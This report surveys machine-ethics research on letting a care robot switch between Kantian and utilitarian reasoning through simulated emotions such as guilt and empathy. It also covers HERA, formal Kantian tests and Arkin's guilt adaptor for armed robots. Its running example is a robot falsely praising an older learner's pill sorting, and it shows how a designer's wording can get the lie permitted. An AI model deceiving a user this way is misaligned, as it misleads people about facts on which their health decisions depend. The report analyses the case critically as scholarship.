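# How a robot might switch between Kantian and consequentialist ethics through moral emotions

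## Why a robot might carry more than one moral theory

Machine ethics is the attempt to enable machines to make moral decisions themselves. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Penn State have been studying one case since 2019, in which a small humanoid robot teaches an older adult to sort pills into an organizer. The robot monitors her work and comments on the result. She makes mistakes and grows frustrated. The robot can assess her work accurately and risk her abandoning the training, or it can give undeserved praise so that she continues.

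Either choice has a drawback. Cruz, Chen and colleagues note in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* that sorting one's own pills increases autonomy and is a common motor exercise for patients with Parkinson's disease, and that some patients refuse the training because struggling embarrasses them. Those who refuse lose both benefits. But wrongly sorted pills can kill, so Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) class the task as high-risk in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. Their low-risk comparison is a game of Connect Four in which the robot may let a child win. In both cases the robot would deceive someone for that person's own benefit, which the researchers call "other-deception".

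A good human trainer would probably first try a third option, truthful encouragement ("most of these are wrong, but you were quicker than yesterday"). The case leaves this option out, but it is still useful because it sets honesty against kindness, and moral philosophers have very different ways of choosing between them.

### Three theories and one white lie

Deontologists hold that an act can be right or wrong whatever its results. The best known is Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who based morality on a single principle, the categorical imperative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy*, Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton describe this principle as a requirement of reason that binds all rational agents, whatever they want.

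Under the universal-law formula, one of Kant's several formulations of the principle, you may act only on a maxim (roughly, a personal policy) that you could at the same time will as a law for everyone. For example, Brewminate's *Kant and the Categorical Imperative*, an introductory chapter, argues that nobody can reasonably want promise-breaking as a general policy, because promising would become useless if nobody kept promises. False praise seems to fail in the same way. If every trainer praised bad work whenever the truth would upset the learner, learners would stop believing praise, and the lie would no longer comfort anyone.

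Under the humanity formula, people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets this standing as based on humanity's potential for freedom. A learner who is falsely told that her pills are in order, and believes it, cannot freely decide whether to practise more or ask a relative for help, because the lie hides the fact on which her decision depends. This is so even if the lie was for her own good. A framework's verdict on an act can be "permitted", "forbidden" or "required", and the Kantian verdict on false praise is "forbidden".

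Kant also denied moral worth to a dutiful act done only out of sympathy, because such an act matches duty by accident, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His defenders reply that he left plenty of room for emotion, provided that duty stays decisive. On either reading, his theory is an awkward fit for a robot whose emotions determine when duty counts.

Consequentialists hold that only results make acts right or wrong. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, look for the act that does the most good for everyone it affects. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (human-robot interaction) (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) mentions one method, which is to list the parties and assess the benefits and harms to each. In the pill-sorting lesson, the answer depends on facts such as whether a nurse checks the organizer before anyone swallows a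 pill. If a nurse does, a mistake would do little harm, and a lie that keeps the learner practising may well do the most good. Without that check, a utilitarian would probably want the learner to be told the truth.

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, drew on both traditions in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that people have several duties at once, and that each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. A trainer has a duty to be truthful, a duty to help the learner and a duty to keep her from harm. When half the pills are in the wrong compartments, truthfulness and the avoidance of harm both favour telling her, and together they easily outweigh kindness. When she misplaces one sweet in a practice round, kindness might outweigh truthfulness. Ross gave no formula for the weights and left them to judgement, which is reasonable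 advice for a person but doesn't help a programmer much.

### The 2019 proposal

With the nurse in the room, a Kantian tells the learner the truth and a utilitarian may praise her, but someone still has to build the robot. Ronald Arkin, Jason Borenstein and Alan Wagner took up this problem in *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, an extended abstract for the 2019 conference of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. They observe that a morally competent robot looks difficult or impossible to design when people don't agree on which moral theory is correct, or whether any is. Utilitarianism is easier to turn into software than some of its rivals, but they deny that this should settle the choice of theory.

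They propose a robot that does not rely strictly on any one theory, hoping to "grapple with, and perhaps sidestep" the old dispute. The robot would carry at least three ethical frameworks (utilitarianism, Kant's theory and Ross's duties), each a source of recommendations. When the recommendations diverge, moral emotions guide the choice. Arkin and colleagues put this more strongly in the project paper, saying that the emotions select "which framework should take dominance for a particular situation". Kant's theory might therefore govern one decision and utilitarianism the next. This report calls that arrangement framework switching, and the part of the software that makes the selection the arbiter.

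Arkin and colleagues set aside disagreements within a single framework, at least at first. They acknowledge that utilitarians can differ over whether the number of people affected matters more than how long the effect lasts, and over how wide a group of people to consider. One utilitarian might give most weight to an hour of calm in the training room, another to a year of correct doses. The omission matters because whoever programs utilitarianism into the robot has to choose between such views before any emotion comes into play.

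Arkin and colleagues favor giving a robot several moral theories partly because they find each of the main alternatives too rigid or too narrow. A robot could imitate an ethically competent person, but it might pick up that person's cultural biases, and it is unclear how it would apply what it had learned to new situations. A robot could instead follow preprogrammed legal and ethical rules, which operators can trace to their origins, such as the Geneva Conventions in a military setting. Such rules might work in tightly constrained environments, but the researchers argue that several frameworks would make the robot more adaptable when it meets something new.

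They also suggest that the arrangement resembles human reasoning, since a person may decide differently on meeting the same situation twice. This argument is weaker, because people who change their minds may be tired or in a better mood, and the change doesn't show that they have switched moral theories. Cruz and colleagues, from the same research group, later conceded that it is not even clear to what degree, if any, people apply ethical theories when they face a decision. A robot also doesn't need several theories to be adaptable. The utilitarian who changes the verdict when the nurse leaves is adapting with only one. The remaining reason to consult more than one theory is uncertainty about which is right. That reason is respectable, but it doesn't by itself justify letting emotions choose among them.

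### What the project set out to test

The short abstract and the project paper, both from 2019, describe plans and report no trials of emotional switching. The researchers prepared the project paper for a conference on robot ethics and standards in London that July. The US National Science Foundation funded the research through two linked grants. *Do the Right Thing*, Penn State's record of its award, lists $400,000 and a term from February 2019 to January 2024. The researchers planned to use pill sorting and the child's game as test cases, with the humanoid robot Pepper at Penn State and the smaller Nao and Milo robots at Georgia Tech. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, later presented a partial design that left moral emotions as an extension to be added.

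Arkin and colleagues set themselves four research questions:

1. Can a robot that analyses a situation from several ethical frameworks do the right thing in a particular context?
2. Does its ethical performance improve with experience, by the standard of expert consensus or of "folk morality"?
3. Can the approach adapt to different environments and situations?
4. Does the robot make better ethical decisions with several frameworks than with one?

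"Folk morality" is the project's name for what ordinary survey respondents say is right, without applying a named theory.

The fourth question matters most, and answering it requires a standard of "better". The project paper offers two: whether ethics experts would endorse the robot's act, and whether the act matches what people typically do in similar circumstances. Both have problems. The proposal starts from the fact that moral philosophers disagree, so expert consensus will often be missing in the cases that need an arbiter, though the paper does qualify this standard with "where available". Agreement with ordinary people is easier to measure, but a robot built only to match majority opinion could look up the survey answer and would not need moral theories or emotions such as guilt. Several frameworks would be useful only if they helped the robot in situations the surveys had not covered,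 or if they corrected the majority when it was wrong. Such a correction would count as a failure if the standard is agreement with ordinary people.

In their later paper *A Metaethical Reflection*, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner point out that even within one culture, adults disagree sharply about how strictly to treat children, so there may be no single right way for a robot to play a game with a child. They conclude that there are currently too many technical and non-technical concerns to deploy a robot that tries to reason ethically like a human.

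### Which emotions, and whose

Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner took their list of moral emotions from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. *The Moral Emotions* (Haidt, 2003) provisionally defines these as emotions linked to the welfare of society, or at least of people other than the one who feels them. Haidt looks for two features. The emotion can be triggered by events in which the person has no stake, as when a newspaper report of an injustice makes a reader angry, and it inclines the person to help others or uphold the social order. Both features come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between moral emotions and other emotions. Haidt sorts the main moral emotions into four families, and the last column here adds examples from the pill-sorting lesson.

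| Family | Emotions | In the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Other-condemning | Contempt, anger, disgust | A daughter learns that a trainer hid her mother's errors, and is angry |
| Self-conscious | Shame, embarrassment, guilt | The learner is embarrassed by her slips; a trainer feels guilty about a lie |
| Other-suffering | Compassion | A trainer sees that the learner is close to tears and wants to help |
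| Other-praising | Gratitude, elevation | The learner is grateful for a trainer's patience |

An emotion can be "moral" in this sense without being good. Haidt insists that emotions which lead to ostracism and murderous vengeance belong to human moral nature as much as those which lead to kindness, and he notes that contempt weakens compassion. So an emotion's place in the taxonomy is no evidence that it would steer a robot towards the better act. Arkin and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by starting with positive moral emotions, using empathy as their worked example. Arkin had already built a software component for guilt with Patrick Ulam in 2009.

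Another difficulty is that frustration, the feeling that drives the pill-sorting case, is not in Haidt's four families of moral emotions. He mentions it as a trigger for the simple anger that rats and toddlers show when something blocks their goal, and he contrasts that with the anger people feel at unjustified treatment. The learner's embarrassment is on Haidt's list, and so is the compassion a trainer might feel for her, but a robot that responds directly to her frustration with a pill organizer is not responding to a moral emotion in his sense.

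The proposal is ambiguous throughout about whose emotional state guides the robot's choice of theory. In *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, the decision is "mediated by the emotional, or simulated emotional, state of the agent (human or robot)". The project paper begins with the robot's moral emotional state and later relies on the moral emotions of "those people involved". In Penn State's record, a simulated emotional state guides the robot in one sentence, and the robot models the human's emotional state a few sentences later. A robot's simulated emotion and its estimate of a person's emotion are different quantities, and an arbiter could use either or both.

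In the pill-sorting lesson, the robot's simulated guilt and the learner's frustration can favour opposite actions. Suppose the robot praised the learner falsely yesterday and she then put a heart drug in the wrong compartment. The robot's guilt level, which the software raises after harm, would push it towards honesty today, but her visible frustration would push it towards another comforting lie. Empathy connects the two because the robot would compute a level of its own from her frustration, but someone still has to decide how much that level should count against guilt.

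The robot's reading of the learner's emotions and its own simulated guilt can also go wrong in different ways. An observer could correct the robot if it classed a calm learner as frustrated. But if its guilt level is too low, there is no real feeling to check the number against, so the designers have to argue about what it should be. The objection that a machine has no emotions to consult therefore applies only to the simulated guilt. A more practical worry about reading the learner's emotions is that a robot that switches to comforting lies whenever it detects distress will deceive people who are easily upset, who may need accurate information about their pills just as much as the calm people who are told the truth.

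## How a robot derives a Kantian and a consequentialist verdict

Before the robot in the pill-sorting lesson can use an emotion to choose between Kantian and utilitarian ethics, it needs a verdict from each. In software, an ethical framework is a procedure that takes a description of the situation and returns a verdict on each available action. A utilitarian procedure requires the possible outcomes of each action, how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. A Kantian procedure requires a description of what the robot would do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. The robot's camera can detect three pills in the wrong compartments and a frown on the learner's face, but someone has to supply the rest of the information these procedures require.

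### Adding up the outcomes

The utilitarian procedure lists the outcomes of each action, assigns each outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the robot can either praise the learner falsely or tell her the truth. The numbers in this example are invented, and L is how bad it would be if she swallowed a wrong pill.

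| Outcome | Value | Probability after false praise | Probability after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps practising | +10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| She has a false belief about her pills | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| She swallows a wrong pill | −L | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The totals are:

- False praise: (0.9 × 10) − 1 − 0.10L = 8 − 0.10L
- Truth: (0.5 × 10) − 0.02L = 5 − 0.02L

False praise scores higher than the truth whenever L is below 37.5. If the designer sets L at 20, false praise scores 6 and the truth 4.6, so the robot lies. Raising L to 100 changes the scores to −2 and 3, so the robot is honest, even though the learner, the pills and the probabilities are the same. A nurse who catches nine errors in ten would cut both probabilities of a wrong pill to a tenth of their value and raise the threshold to 375, so the robot would lie even with L at 100.

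The designer only needs to judge whether L is above or below the threshold, which here means whether taking a pill in error is more than about four times as bad as continued practice is good. It surely is for a heart drug, but probably isn't for a vitamin taken on the wrong day. A robot that can't tell the two pills apart needs to use some average of the two harms.

A missing option can distort the result as much as a wrong value. The researchers' version of the case did not include truthful encouragement. Suppose it keeps the learner practising with probability 0.8 and leaves the risk of a wrong pill at 0.02. Its total is then 8 − 0.02L, which is higher than the total for false praise for every positive L. On these numbers, a utilitarian robot would never lie if this third option were on its list.

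### HERA: one model, several principles

A robot that consults several ethical theories should give each of them the same facts, or the theories may disagree merely because their inputs differ. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes a software library that does this, called HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"). A programmer describes a situation once, as a causal model, and the software checks the model against several principles.

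The model lists the possible actions and their consequences, each of which is either true or false. An equation for each consequence specifies which actions or other consequences bring it about, and no consequence may depend on itself, directly or indirectly. The programmer also gives each action and consequence a whole-number value and records what each action is intended to achieve. Each principle is a set of logical formulas, and an action is permissible under it if the formulas hold in the model.

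One of their test cases is close to the pill-sorting lesson. A care robot wants the elderly Mr Smith to exercise, so it tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie causes a false belief (−1), the belief motivates him, the motivation gets him exercising, and the exercise makes him healthy (+5). Without the lie he stays unhealthy (−5). HERA returned three different assessments:

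- The utilitarian principle permits only the lie, which totals 4 against −5 for honesty.
- The principle of double effect, which tolerates harm as a side effect but never as a means, forbids the lie, because the false belief is what gets him to exercise.
- A principle based on Pareto dominance permits both options, because each is better than the other in one respect and worse in another.

All three principles were applied to the same model, so the disagreement comes from the principles themselves. Lindner and colleagues make two suggestions, neither of which requires emotion. Such disagreement could prompt the robot to hesitate and ask people what they think is right, and an action that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people.

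The basic model has no probabilities for outcomes. False praise either leads to a swallowed error or it doesn't, so the model can't represent a nurse who catches nine errors in ten. HERA does use probabilities for uncertainty about what people value. The robot can hold several models that differ on what is good and revise its confidence in each as it watches people. In the demonstration, a robot starts out not knowing whether people value cakes or deaths. After it observes someone praising a cake, its confidence that cakes are good rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

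This would ease the designer's work, but the demonstration wouldn't settle the value of L. The update depends only on whether an outcome is good or bad, and everyone already agrees that swallowing the wrong pill is bad. The robot would need to learn how bad that is compared with abandoning the training. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) object more generally to learning values from behaviour, arguing that people's actual preferences, biases included, cannot establish what anyone ought to do. For example, busy trainers could wrongly teach a robot that a missed error hardly matters.

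### Is the learner merely a means?

The principles in that version of HERA did not include Kant's. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added the humanity formula. Their models also list the people involved, the goals of each action, and whether each action or consequence affects a person positively or negatively. They then define the terms of the formula:

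- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none of its goals affects her negatively.
- An action treats a person as a means if the action itself, or something it brings about, affects her and helps to cause one of the goals. A broader reading counts everyone whom the action or its direct consequences affect, whether or not the effect serves a goal.
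- An action is permitted if everyone whom it treats as a means is also someone whom it treats as an end.

The false praise can be written as a small model of this kind:

- false belief := false praise
- keeps practising := false belief
- swallows a wrong pill := false belief and no nurse

The robot's only goal is that the learner keeps practising. The false belief affects her negatively and helps bring about that goal, so the robot treats her as a means. But the goal affects her positively, so the robot also treats her as an end and judges the lie permitted.

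Most Kantians would be surprised by this verdict, because a benefit to the learner doesn't make up for hiding a fact she needs for her own decision. The definitions don't take her consent into account. The swallowed pill doesn't affect the verdict either, because it is neither a goal nor a step towards one. Lindner and Bentzen say they are not trying to give a correct interpretation of Kant, but to show that their version of his ideas is useful in machine ethics. That is a fair aim, but a robot that presented this result as the Kantian verdict would mislead people.

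The verdict changes when the programmer states a different goal. Suppose the robot praises the learner so that the clinic can report a high completion rate, and her practice is only a means to that. No goal now benefits her, so the robot treats her merely as a means and the lie is forbidden, even though its words and their effects on her are the same. Lindner and Bentzen show the same effect with a man who gives Alice flowers so that Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Their program forbids the gift, even though it harms nobody, but permits it if Alice's happiness is also a goal.

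The two readings of "means" can give different verdicts when someone else is at risk. Suppose the learner's husband takes his pills from the same organizer, and the lie leads him to take a wrong one. His mishap doesn't help keep her practising, so under the narrow reading he is not a means and the lie remains permitted. Under the broad reading he counts as a means because the lie affects him, and the lie is forbidden because no goal benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

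### Could everyone act on the same maxim?

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), T. M. Powers examined the idea of automating Kant's other test, the universal-law formula. According to Lindner and Bentzen, he suggested three kinds of logic that might be suitable but did not develop a detailed formalisation or a program.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote a program that applies Kant's formula of universal law. The program represents a maxim as circumstances, an act and a goal, and follows Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of the formula, on which a maxim is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone acted on it. On an older interpretation, a maxim is wrong if the act would become impossible once everyone acted on it. That rules out false promises, which need a practice of promising, but not killing, which stays possible however many people kill. Korsgaard's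 interpretation also rules out killing for an advantage, because the killer could not securely enjoy the advantage if everyone did the same.

The test has four steps:

1. Write the maxim as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G".
2. Suppose that everyone acts on it.
3. Work out whether the act still achieves the goal.
4. If it does not, prohibit the act.

Singh carries out the steps in Isabelle, software that constructs and checks logical proofs and can list the facts behind each conclusion. A designer could therefore see why the robot reached its verdict.

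For the pill-sorting lesson, one maxim would be: "When a learner has made mistakes and is upset, I will tell her that her pills are in order, so that she believes it and keeps practising." Singh's general argument against lies of this kind assumes that if everyone told a particular falsehood, nobody would believe it. The maxim achieves its goal only if the learner believes the praise, so it defeats itself and the verdict is "forbidden".

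Singh's program permits jokes, even when they are knowing falsehoods, because their purpose is to amuse and nobody has to believe them. This is sensible, but it also lets the programmer get the lie permitted by how he or she words the goal. Suppose the maxim is "When a learner is upset, I will say 'well done' to cheer her up." Belief isn't part of the stated goal, so the remark fits Singh's definition of a joke and the program would permit it. The praise cheers her up only if she believes it, but the program relies on the goal as the programmer wrote it.

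A maxim can also pass the test if its circumstances are narrow enough. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes because too few people have that name for their lies to undermine general trust. A robot's maxim could likewise specify one learner and one afternoon. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection, and the natural reply is that a name is morally irrelevant. Singh accepts that someone must then define which circumstances are relevant, and leaves that to future work. Turning a real situation into a maxim is also an open problem.

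Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, closes this loophole by leaving circumstances out of maxims, which in his logic contain only an act and a purpose. The robot's maxim therefore can't include "when the pills are only sweets for practice", which seems to be a relevant circumstance. A programmer can also bring the detail back by describing the act more narrowly. Olson admits that his test depends on such descriptions, and that it may permit a murder if someone accurately describes it as destroying "a collection of cells". He concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes human moral judgement.

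Kim and colleagues offer a better defence against tailoring. They test an "action plan", which pairs an act with the reasons the agent takes to justify it, stated in their most general form. A thief who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it must write "an item on display in a shop" rather than "a watch", since he would have stolen a ring for the same reasons. When software controls the vehicle in their ambulance example, they treat the software's designer as the agent. So the designer of the pill-sorting robot would have to say honestly what justifies false praise, and no honest designer thinks the learner's name does. This is good discipline for the people who write the maxims, but the software cannot check whether they were honest.

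### The facts a Kantian test needs

Kim and colleagues also show how much a Kantian verdict can depend on evidence. To pass their test, an agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way while those reasons still applied to the agent. This condition is derived by logic, but checking whether an action meets it takes observation. For the watch, researchers could ask shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. For an ambulance that uses its siren on every trip, they could ask drivers whether they would start to ignore sirens.

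The robot must likewise ask whether praise would still keep learners going if every trainer praised everyone who was upset. Under Singh's assumption about trust, it would not. Olson uses an even stronger assumption in his main example, where people believe a promise to repay money only if nobody ever makes such a promise falsely. He grants, citing Powers, that promising survives an occasional broken promise, and that his logic would need terms such as "few" and "most" to represent this. Praise may survive more insincerity than promising does, since many people enjoy a compliment from a grandmother who compliments everyone. If a survey found that learners respond to praise in the same way, the false praise would pass the test.

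Singh argues that Kantian ethics needs much less data than consequentialism, because an act has the same form whether it affects one person or a million. That is true of the maxim, but the test also requires predicting how people would behave in a world that nobody has observed, and one wrong assumption can reverse the verdict.

A robot that lacks a relevant fact tends to judge a maxim permissible. Under Olson's test, a maxim is permissible unless there is a contradiction between acting on it and everyone's acting on it. His proof against the false promise needs three background facts, including the one about belief in promises. A robot without that fact couldn't complete the proof and would probably permit the promise. This is a bad way for a safety check to fail, because a robot would permit more if it knew less about people.

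The lie would probably also pass the test of respect for autonomy that Kim and colleagues add. Under this test, an agent may not adopt a plan that it must regard as incompatible with another person's ethical plan, unless that person gives informed consent. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed passes, because she planned to cross only if no car was coming. In the case of the lie, the learner might plan to correct any mistake before she takes her pills. False praise makes the correction much less likely, but she could still notice the mistake herself, and the test requires only that the praise and the correction could both happen. Kim and colleagues apply the test this leniently when they allow a driver to brake hard in front of another car because a crash can be avoided, even if that is improbable.

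The designer's inputs can therefore determine whether the two theories conflict. If L is 20 and the maxim mentions the learner's belief, the utilitarian sum requires false praise and the universal-law test forbids it. If the maxim is instead about cheering her up, both procedures accept the praise. If L is 100, both accept telling the truth, however the maxim is worded. Only the first of these four combinations leaves a conflict for guilt or empathy to settle. A designer could remove that conflict, perhaps without noticing, before the robot consults an emotion.

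### How the work grows

A computer can finish the utilitarian sum immediately when there are two options and three outcomes. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, worked out how much more computation larger problems need. He begins with an agent that can ask an infallible source, which he calls an oracle, what any action would lead to. Comparing single actions is then easy, because doubling the number of actions only about doubles the time.

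Combinations of actions are much harder to evaluate, because the value of a plan need not equal the sum of the values of its actions. Four possible actions give 15 combinations, or 64 if their order matters. In teaching it usually does, since praise feels different after criticism than before it. A robot with 20 possible remarks would have just over a million combinations to compare, or about 6.6 quintillion if order matters.

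A real robot has no oracle, so it must estimate the effects of its actions. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Stenseke reports that exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method always keeps the running time from growing impractically long as the networks grow. Approximation is also NP-hard in general. Simple networks are manageable, and a single chain from praise to belief to practice is among the easiest. But a chain would leave out the learner's tiredness, which might affect both her willingness to practise and her care in reading labels. If the robot must also plan over an unlimited future with only a partial view of its surroundings, finding the best policy is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every such problem.

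Kantian ethics may also face these difficulties. Singh, following Powers, expects applying formal rules to be computationally easier than predicting consequences. Stenseke finds that rule-based ethics has difficulties too, and attributes them to the generality of the rules and the logic needed to apply them. Singh's formalisation is only about 100 lines of code on top of an existing library, but a person translates each case into logic before the program evaluates it.

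Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". His results mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't rule out a robot that gives decent answers in a training room. He also notes that the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging acts and did not require anyone to calculate before each one. A utilitarian designer could therefore do the calculation in advance and give the robot a simple rule, such as never to praise wrongly sorted medicine. The robot could follow that rule instantly, and in this lesson its verdict would match the Kantian one. The Georgia Tech group later had the robot use stored expert answers instead of calculating new ones from the theories.

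## How guilt and empathy are turned into numbers

When the Kantian and utilitarian verdicts on false praise differ, an emotional arbiter needs a level of guilt or empathy to choose between them. The Georgia Tech group already had a method for computing one. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) presented a prototype that uses a number for guilt to change what a robot does next. They first designed it for armed aircraft and illustrated it on the battlefield, but believed that the method would also suit eldercare and might extend to compassion and empathy. The pill-sorting robot would use the empathy formula in the 2019 project paper, which is nearly the same as their guilt formula.

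### Guilt in an armed robot

The adaptor came out of a project on armed robots that act without human control, for which the US Army Research Office gave Arkin $300,000 over three years, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM. Another component, the ethical governor, blocks attacks that would break the laws of war. The adaptor comes into play when an attack that the governor allowed does more harm than the robot expected. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works:

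1. Before firing, the robot estimates the unintended damage in three categories: noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings.
2. After firing, it assesses the actual damage in the same categories, using its sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence.
3. If the actual damage in any category exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the software computes an amount of guilt and adds it to a running total. The margin can be zero, so that one unexpected death is enough.
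4. Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive class. When the total passes a threshold, the software disables that class.
5. When the total reaches a maximum, the software disables every weapon. The robot can still do reconnaissance.

Human criticism of the robot's conduct can also raise the total. Arkin and colleagues chose guilt over shame because people who feel guilty condemn a particular act and have the chance to do better next time, whereas people who feel ashamed condemn their whole self. They use "guilt" to mean only a variable that modifies the robot's behaviour, and don't claim that the robot feels anything.

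They tested the adaptor in a simulator, with an unmanned helicopter patrolling between two zones in which it was allowed to attack. It carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, and the maximum guilt level was 100. In the first zone it bombed an enemy unit, expecting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then found that two noncombatants had died, and the robot detected a badly damaged building. The software computed its guilt as follows:

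| Quantity | Weight | Value in this attack | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target's military importance allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The values in the last two rows show how far the robot had underestimated the damage, which was one step in each case. The contributions add up to 77. The software multiplied this by 0.75, the factor for a mission of medium importance, and got 57.75, which was enough to disable the bombs. In the second zone the helicopter had to use its missiles. More noncombatants died and the total reached the maximum, so the software disabled all the remaining weapons.

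The simulation showed that the software did what its designers had specified, but not that guilt saves lives, because the test did not compare the adaptor with anything simpler. A rule such as "no more bombs after the first unexpected death" would have had the same effect after the first attack. Arkin and colleagues say that they chose the numbers arbitrarily and wanted only a proof of concept.

### What the guilt number measures

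Of the 77 points, 75 come from the robot's estimation errors and only two from the deaths. If the robot had correctly predicted the deaths and the damage to the building, step 3 would have added no guilt. Arkin and colleagues intend this, since they hold that guilt should result only from unintended effects, and the governor is supposed to weigh the expected deaths before the attack. But people also feel guilty about harm they foresaw. Suppose a human trainer falsely praises the learner, expecting her to take a vitamin on the wrong day, and she does. Most people would want the trainer to feel some guilt, but the adaptor's self-assessment would add none, because nothing unexpected happened.

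The calculation also treats importance oddly, because an important target on an important mission lowers the robot's guilt twice. The laws of war tolerate more unintended harm when the military gain is greater, and the last two rows of the table already allow for this by counting only the damage beyond what the target's importance allows. The sum is then multiplied by 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same attack would add 77, 57.75 or 38.5 points. Two such attacks would disable every weapon on a mission of low or medium importance, but on a mission of high importance the total would reach only 77.

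The infinite weight for friendly casualties causes a smaller problem, because zero times infinity is undefined and the published sum treats it as zero. A weight of 200 would have served the same purpose, since one friendly death would then add at least 100 points even on the most important mission.

### Whether guilt can fall

The running total can only rise during a mission, so the adaptor never restores a weapon on its own. Once guilt has reached the maximum, the robot stays disarmed until people review its conduct after it returns. Under the design, the robot would use that review to add new prohibitions to its rules, but the group had not yet built this step.

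Operators can override the restriction if they accept responsibility and submit to an external review. Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* that when the robot refuses to attack, two people must sign off before it uses a weapon, and a message goes to military lawyers. He did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use the system. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 59% of participants in an online survey for the same project thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the figure is a poor guide to public opinion.

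A guilt total that only rises makes sense for an armed robot. If the total is too high, the robot loses access to a bomb that it could have used properly. This may put its own side at a disadvantage, but it makes the robot less dangerous to civilians. Arbitrary weights are tolerable when most errors make the robot more cautious.

With the pill-sorting robot, an error in either direction could do harm. Too much empathy could lead it to hide a dangerous mistake, and too little could lead the learner to give up a useful exercise. The adaptor also never chooses between moral theories. The prohibitions taken from the laws of war stay in force at every level of guilt, and guilt only adds restrictions. In the 2019 proposal, a change in an emotion could switch the robot to utilitarian reasoning and so lift the Kantian prohibition on lying. The adaptor is a precedent for using a simulated emotion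 to restrict what a robot does, but it gives little support to using one to decide which prohibitions apply.

### A questionnaire about guilt

The guilt formula came from a psychology study in which Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, of the Catholic University of Leuven, examined what makes people feel guilty. The study is also the first chapter of Smits's 2003 dissertation, *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses*. The researchers asked 46 high-school students to describe times they had felt guilty, and selected ten stories. In one, a student copies a friend's homework and gets the same grade. In another, someone passes on a friend's secret.

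Smits and De Boeck drew five components of guilt from the psychological literature: responsibility, violating a norm, judging oneself negatively, worrying about the act, and wanting to make amends. After a trial with twelve judges, they dropped responsibility and negative self-judgement. The judges agreed so closely about responsibility that it seemed to depend on the story, not the reader. Their answers about negative self-judgement were almost indistinguishable from those about norm violation, with a correlation of 0.98.

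In the main study, 268 students aged 17 to 19 imagined themselves in each of the ten stories. They rated whether they had violated a moral, religious or personal code, whether they would worry, whether they would want to make amends, and whether they would feel guilty. Smits and De Boeck then fitted two equations. For one person in one situation, they are:

logit(P) = a(β − θ)

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + τ

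The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the probability that the person reports guilt.
- logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). It is zero when P is one half, positive when P is higher and negative when P is lower.
- β is the power of the situation to make people feel guilty.
- θ is the person's guilt threshold. Someone with a low threshold feels guilty easily.
- a is a positive whole number that sets how sharply the answers depend on the gap between β and θ.
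- β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the strengths with which the situation evokes norm violation, worry and the wish to make amends.
- σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the weights of those components.
- τ is a constant.

A situation whose power equals the person's threshold gives an even chance of guilt. Worry had the largest weight, 0.591, followed by the wish to make amends at 0.300 and norm violation at 0.245, and the constant was −0.082. One story is about breaking up with someone who turns out to have been in love with you. Its power is:

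(0.245 × −0.245) + (0.591 × 0.507) + (0.300 × 0.089) − 0.082 = 0.184

The value of a for this story was 2. A student with a threshold of 0 therefore has a logit of 0.368, which corresponds to a 59% chance of reporting guilt. The chance is 16% for a student with a threshold of 1.

The model fitted well. Across the ten stories, the powers computed from the components correlated at 0.99 with powers estimated without the weighted-sum rule. Smits also found no sign that the weights differ from person to person, which would be convenient for a robot with only one set of weights. But the evidence comes from only ten stories and one narrow age group, and Smits and De Boeck decline to make strong claims about guilt in general.

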